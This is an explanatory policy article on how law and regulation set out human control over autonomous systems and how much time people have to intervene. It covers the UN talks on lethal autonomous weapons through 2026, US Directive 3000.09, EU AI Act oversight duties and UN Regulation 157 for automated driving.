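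If people can neither stop an action in time nor reverse it, they have to decide before it happens. They can require approval for it if there is time to examine the request properly. If there isn't, they should deny the software permission to take the action unless inaction would do more harm, as it may when a missile is five seconds from a ship.

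## What do law and policy require?

Most rules on human control require that people can stop or overrule a machine, but hardly any state how much time they must have to do it. The main exception is a UN regulation for cars, which normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. The rules for weapons and for high-risk AI rely on words such as "appropriate" and "timely", and largely leave governments, manufacturers and commanders to decide what these mean.

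### The UN draft of December 2025

In 2016, states set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

By December 2025 the experts had a provisional draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, especially the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

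The draft didn't define "context-appropriate". Instead, it listed measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
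- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The chain of command concerns authority. Most of the other measures concern ability, as do separate clauses on testing, training, understandable interfaces and automation bias. The draft addresses time in its limit on duration and its reference to "timely" deactivation, but it sets no minimum time for a person to judge a target. It also allows self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation, so a munition that destroys itself after two hours could satisfy the deactivation clause even if nobody could stop its final dive.

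The article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, describes a useful distinction that Pakistan had proposed between judgement and control. *Judgement* means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. *Control* means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Under time pressure, people can have one without the other. For example, an operator with five seconds to press a stop button has some control but little chance to judge, while a lawyer who reviewed the attack the day before has judged it but can't stop it once it is under way.

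### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in. It's unclear from that description alone whether a gun meant for missiles, such as the Phalanx, is covered, because it isn't aimed at people but can kill them.

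The description also covers components that merely operate together, whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the separate components that find and confirm a target may change from one attack to the next. It could then be hard to say in advance who is operating the system, let alone how much time that person will have.

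Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the rest of the text a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people can understand the use and likely effects of the weapons. It therefore requires ability as well as some form of control, but he mentioned no minimum time for a decision. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which seems to allow limits that they set hours earlier.

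The order of the words was one of the most contested points. Portugal and Pakistan, among others, wanted "human judgement and control" because they feared that "control and human judgement" could include control by the machine itself, 한겨레21 reports. The difference matters because a weapon that keeps itself inside a perimeter is under a kind of control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the final text as affirming that *human* control is required, so the dispute over the two readings may well resume.

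### What they cut

Much of the detail in earlier drafts was cut in the last week. 한겨레21 and another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), record the arguments over some of the cuts.

| Clause | Case for cutting it | Case for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require | Israel: the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm, not foresight of a weapon's effects. United States: another clause already covers this | Austria: it only restates existing law, and nobody had objected before |
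| A requirement that weapons be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Russia, India and Israel: some of the terms are unclear. Turkey: absolute predictability is unrealistic | Pakistan: predictability needn't be absolute. Italy: traceability and explainability help prevent unintended engagements |
| A commitment not to make or acquire weapons that can't be used lawfully | The chair: "shall" sounds like a treaty, but "should" might weaken existing duties | Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss |

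The experts also dropped the limit on the number of engagements and the rule against a weapon materially changing its targets or mission without human approval. These may be the most serious losses for fast weapons, because neither safeguard depends on anyone reacting quickly. A limit on engagements, for example, caps how many targets a weapon can attack by mistake, however bad its sensors are.

Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and covers only the laws of war instead of all international law. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Leaving out design is odd in a text about human control, since designers often determine how many seconds an operator will have to act.

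The cuts leave the text with less guidance for states on what control requires in practice. They don't make any previously unlawful weapon lawful. The text isn't binding, and Panama's delegate stressed that nobody may interpret it in a way that conflicts with existing obligations.

### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

The convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution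 calling for negotiations.

However, the conference needed consensus, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they settled on "develop". The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

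States that want a treaty could also turn to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent for negotiating outside the convention. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the states most able to build such weapons.

### The case for a treaty

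The Red Cross wants binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others, Anews reports. Its main reason is that users have difficulty predicting and limiting what these weapons do, especially when circumstances change after activation. A ban on targeting people would avoid the problem of the fighter who surrenders in the last few seconds, because the weapon wouldn't be allowed to attack fighters. The ban would do less to protect people inside or next to a military object.

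Austria argues that states need legal clarity, because many differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. It also warned in September that another mandate only for discussion wouldn't resolve the open questions. Switzerland wants a binding instrument too, but would accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts. Another delegation raised the legal version of the worry about responsibility gaps; according to a UN transcript, it said that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime.

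### The case against new binding rules

Russia holds that existing law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It expects these weapons to have large advantages that could reduce harm in war. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control.

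The United States praised the September text for explaining how control and human judgement support compliance with the law. It wants experts to work out in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons, through more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

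The American position is stronger than Russia's. Autonomous weapons range from ship defences to munitions that search a town, so working out the details first could produce better rules. Under Russia's position, each state would have an international obligation to maintain human control but could decide for itself what counts as human control, so nobody else could show that it had failed to comply.

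Even with a treaty, it would be hard to verify that a human approves each attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Treaty rules would be easier to verify if they concerned things inspectors can examine, such as test reports, records of each attack and the kinds of targets a weapon is built to recognise.

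### The American directive

The US already has national guidelines of the kind it favours. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. The directive also defines an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

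This second rule requires that the operator be able to act in time, and how much time they have depends on the harm. It is stricter than the usual definition of a human on the loop, which only requires that an override exists. But the directive doesn't specify what damage is unacceptable. An operator who needs 1.2 seconds to stop a Phalanx lets it fire another 90 rounds, which may be acceptable over empty sea but not with the Missouri in the line of fire.

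Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts several categories, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target objects, not people. Some of the weapons whose operators have the least time to act are therefore exempt from this senior-level review.

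There is a good case for this exemption, because such weapons have a narrow task, navies have used them for decades, and delay can kill a crew. They still have to meet the directive's other requirements, such as testing. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is *meant* to hit. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was also defending against what it took for an incoming missile. A sensible policy would keep the exemption for guns at sea and require senior review for any long-range system that could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

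A directive is also easier to change than a treaty or a statute because it is the department's own policy. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, and cars are mostly covered by separate approval rules. But its high-risk category includes some AI used in urgent work, such as systems that rank emergency calls or sort emergency patients.

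The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

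The Act therefore requires ability and authority, more explicitly than either of the weapons texts, but it doesn't mention time. Suppose a dispatcher has ten seconds to check each of the AI's rankings. The dispatcher is trained, may overrule any ranking and has a stop button, but probably can't do much more than agree. A regulator could argue that such a person can't *effectively* oversee anything, or that the employer hasn't provided enough support. The employer could reply that the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate".

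Article 14 is much more precise about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Compliance with this rule is easy to check, but both people can still confirm a match without examining it properly.

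An EU amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Standards bodies could use the delay to specify how to test whether an overseer has enough time.

### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 is far more concrete because it covers a single task. It sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over.

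When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows to a stop in a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or its system has a severe failure.

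For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand to take over early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, so the demand has to come at least 524 metres before the event.

Ten seconds is more than most drivers needed in the takeover experiments, although one driver under no time pressure took 25.7 seconds. The fallback matters more than the exact number, because it stops the car when a driver responds too slowly, rather than letting it crash. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than driving on with nobody in control.

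The regulation doesn't rely on the driver at all when a collision is imminent. The car has to brake or swerve by itself. In its original form, for traffic at up to 60 km/h, the regulation even gave a formula for when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it with enough warning. The time to collision has to exceed:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second. When v is 10, the car must handle the situation if it has more than about 1.2 seconds, which is less than half the average takeover time.

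Drivers can normally override the car by steering or braking. But the car may reduce or suppress their input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The regulation thus allows the hard protection that drivers in Inagaki's simulator didn't fully accept.

Its weak point is how it establishes that a driver is available. The car has to detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. A driver absorbed in a film could pass, because these signs show only that the person in the seat is awake. That person would then have to make sense of the traffic within the ten seconds.

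### What could an inspector check?

| Rule | Ability | Authority | Time | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons draft, December 2025 | Training, testing, clear interfaces | Responsible chain of command | Limited duration, "timely" deactivation | Whether limits exist, but not whether they are tight enough |
| US directive, 2023 | Operators can exercise judgement and stop supervised weapons | Commanders and operators, with senior approval for many weapons | Intended timeframe, and a stop before "unacceptable" damage | Approvals and test records |
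| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, understanding | Explicitly required | None | Stop function, training records, double confirmation |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver available, car able to stop by itself | Driver can override, with an exception | At least ten seconds, with few exceptions | Most of it, on a test track |

An inspector could test a car under Regulation 157 by timing what it does when the driver does nothing. The car also has to record when it was driving itself, when it asked the driver to take over and when it started a fallback manoeuvre, so investigators can compare these times after a crash.

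Under the other rules, the parts that are easiest to check are usually not the most important. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator took a course, but checking whether the operator could use the button in time would require realistic tests and a standard for passing them, which these rules don't supply.

### Does "appropriate" have to be vague?

The United States defended flexible wording to the UN experts in 2018, arguing that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon.

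A single minimum time for human review would not suit every weapon. If a treaty required ten seconds of review before each engagement, ships couldn't use the Phalanx against a missile five seconds away. If it required only one second, to allow for the Phalanx, it would not protect people in a town where a munition is searching for targets. Regulation 157 can use a single number because every car it covers does much the same job on similar roads.

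But a flexible rule can still require a military to write down what is appropriate in each context. For each weapon and type of mission, it could have to state how much time the operator will have, how much time trained operators need in tests, and what protects people if the operator will have less time than that. For a ship's gun, it might state that nobody has time to review individual engagements, so the crew may use automatic mode only in open water with no friendly ships in the line of fire. An inspector could check this statement against the test results and the ship's log.

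Ordinary law also uses vague standards. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and nobody lists in advance everything this involves. This works largely because a court independent of the driver decides afterwards whether the care was reasonable. In most military cases, no independent judge decides whether human control was "appropriate", because the state that must meet the standard usually also decides whether it has met it.
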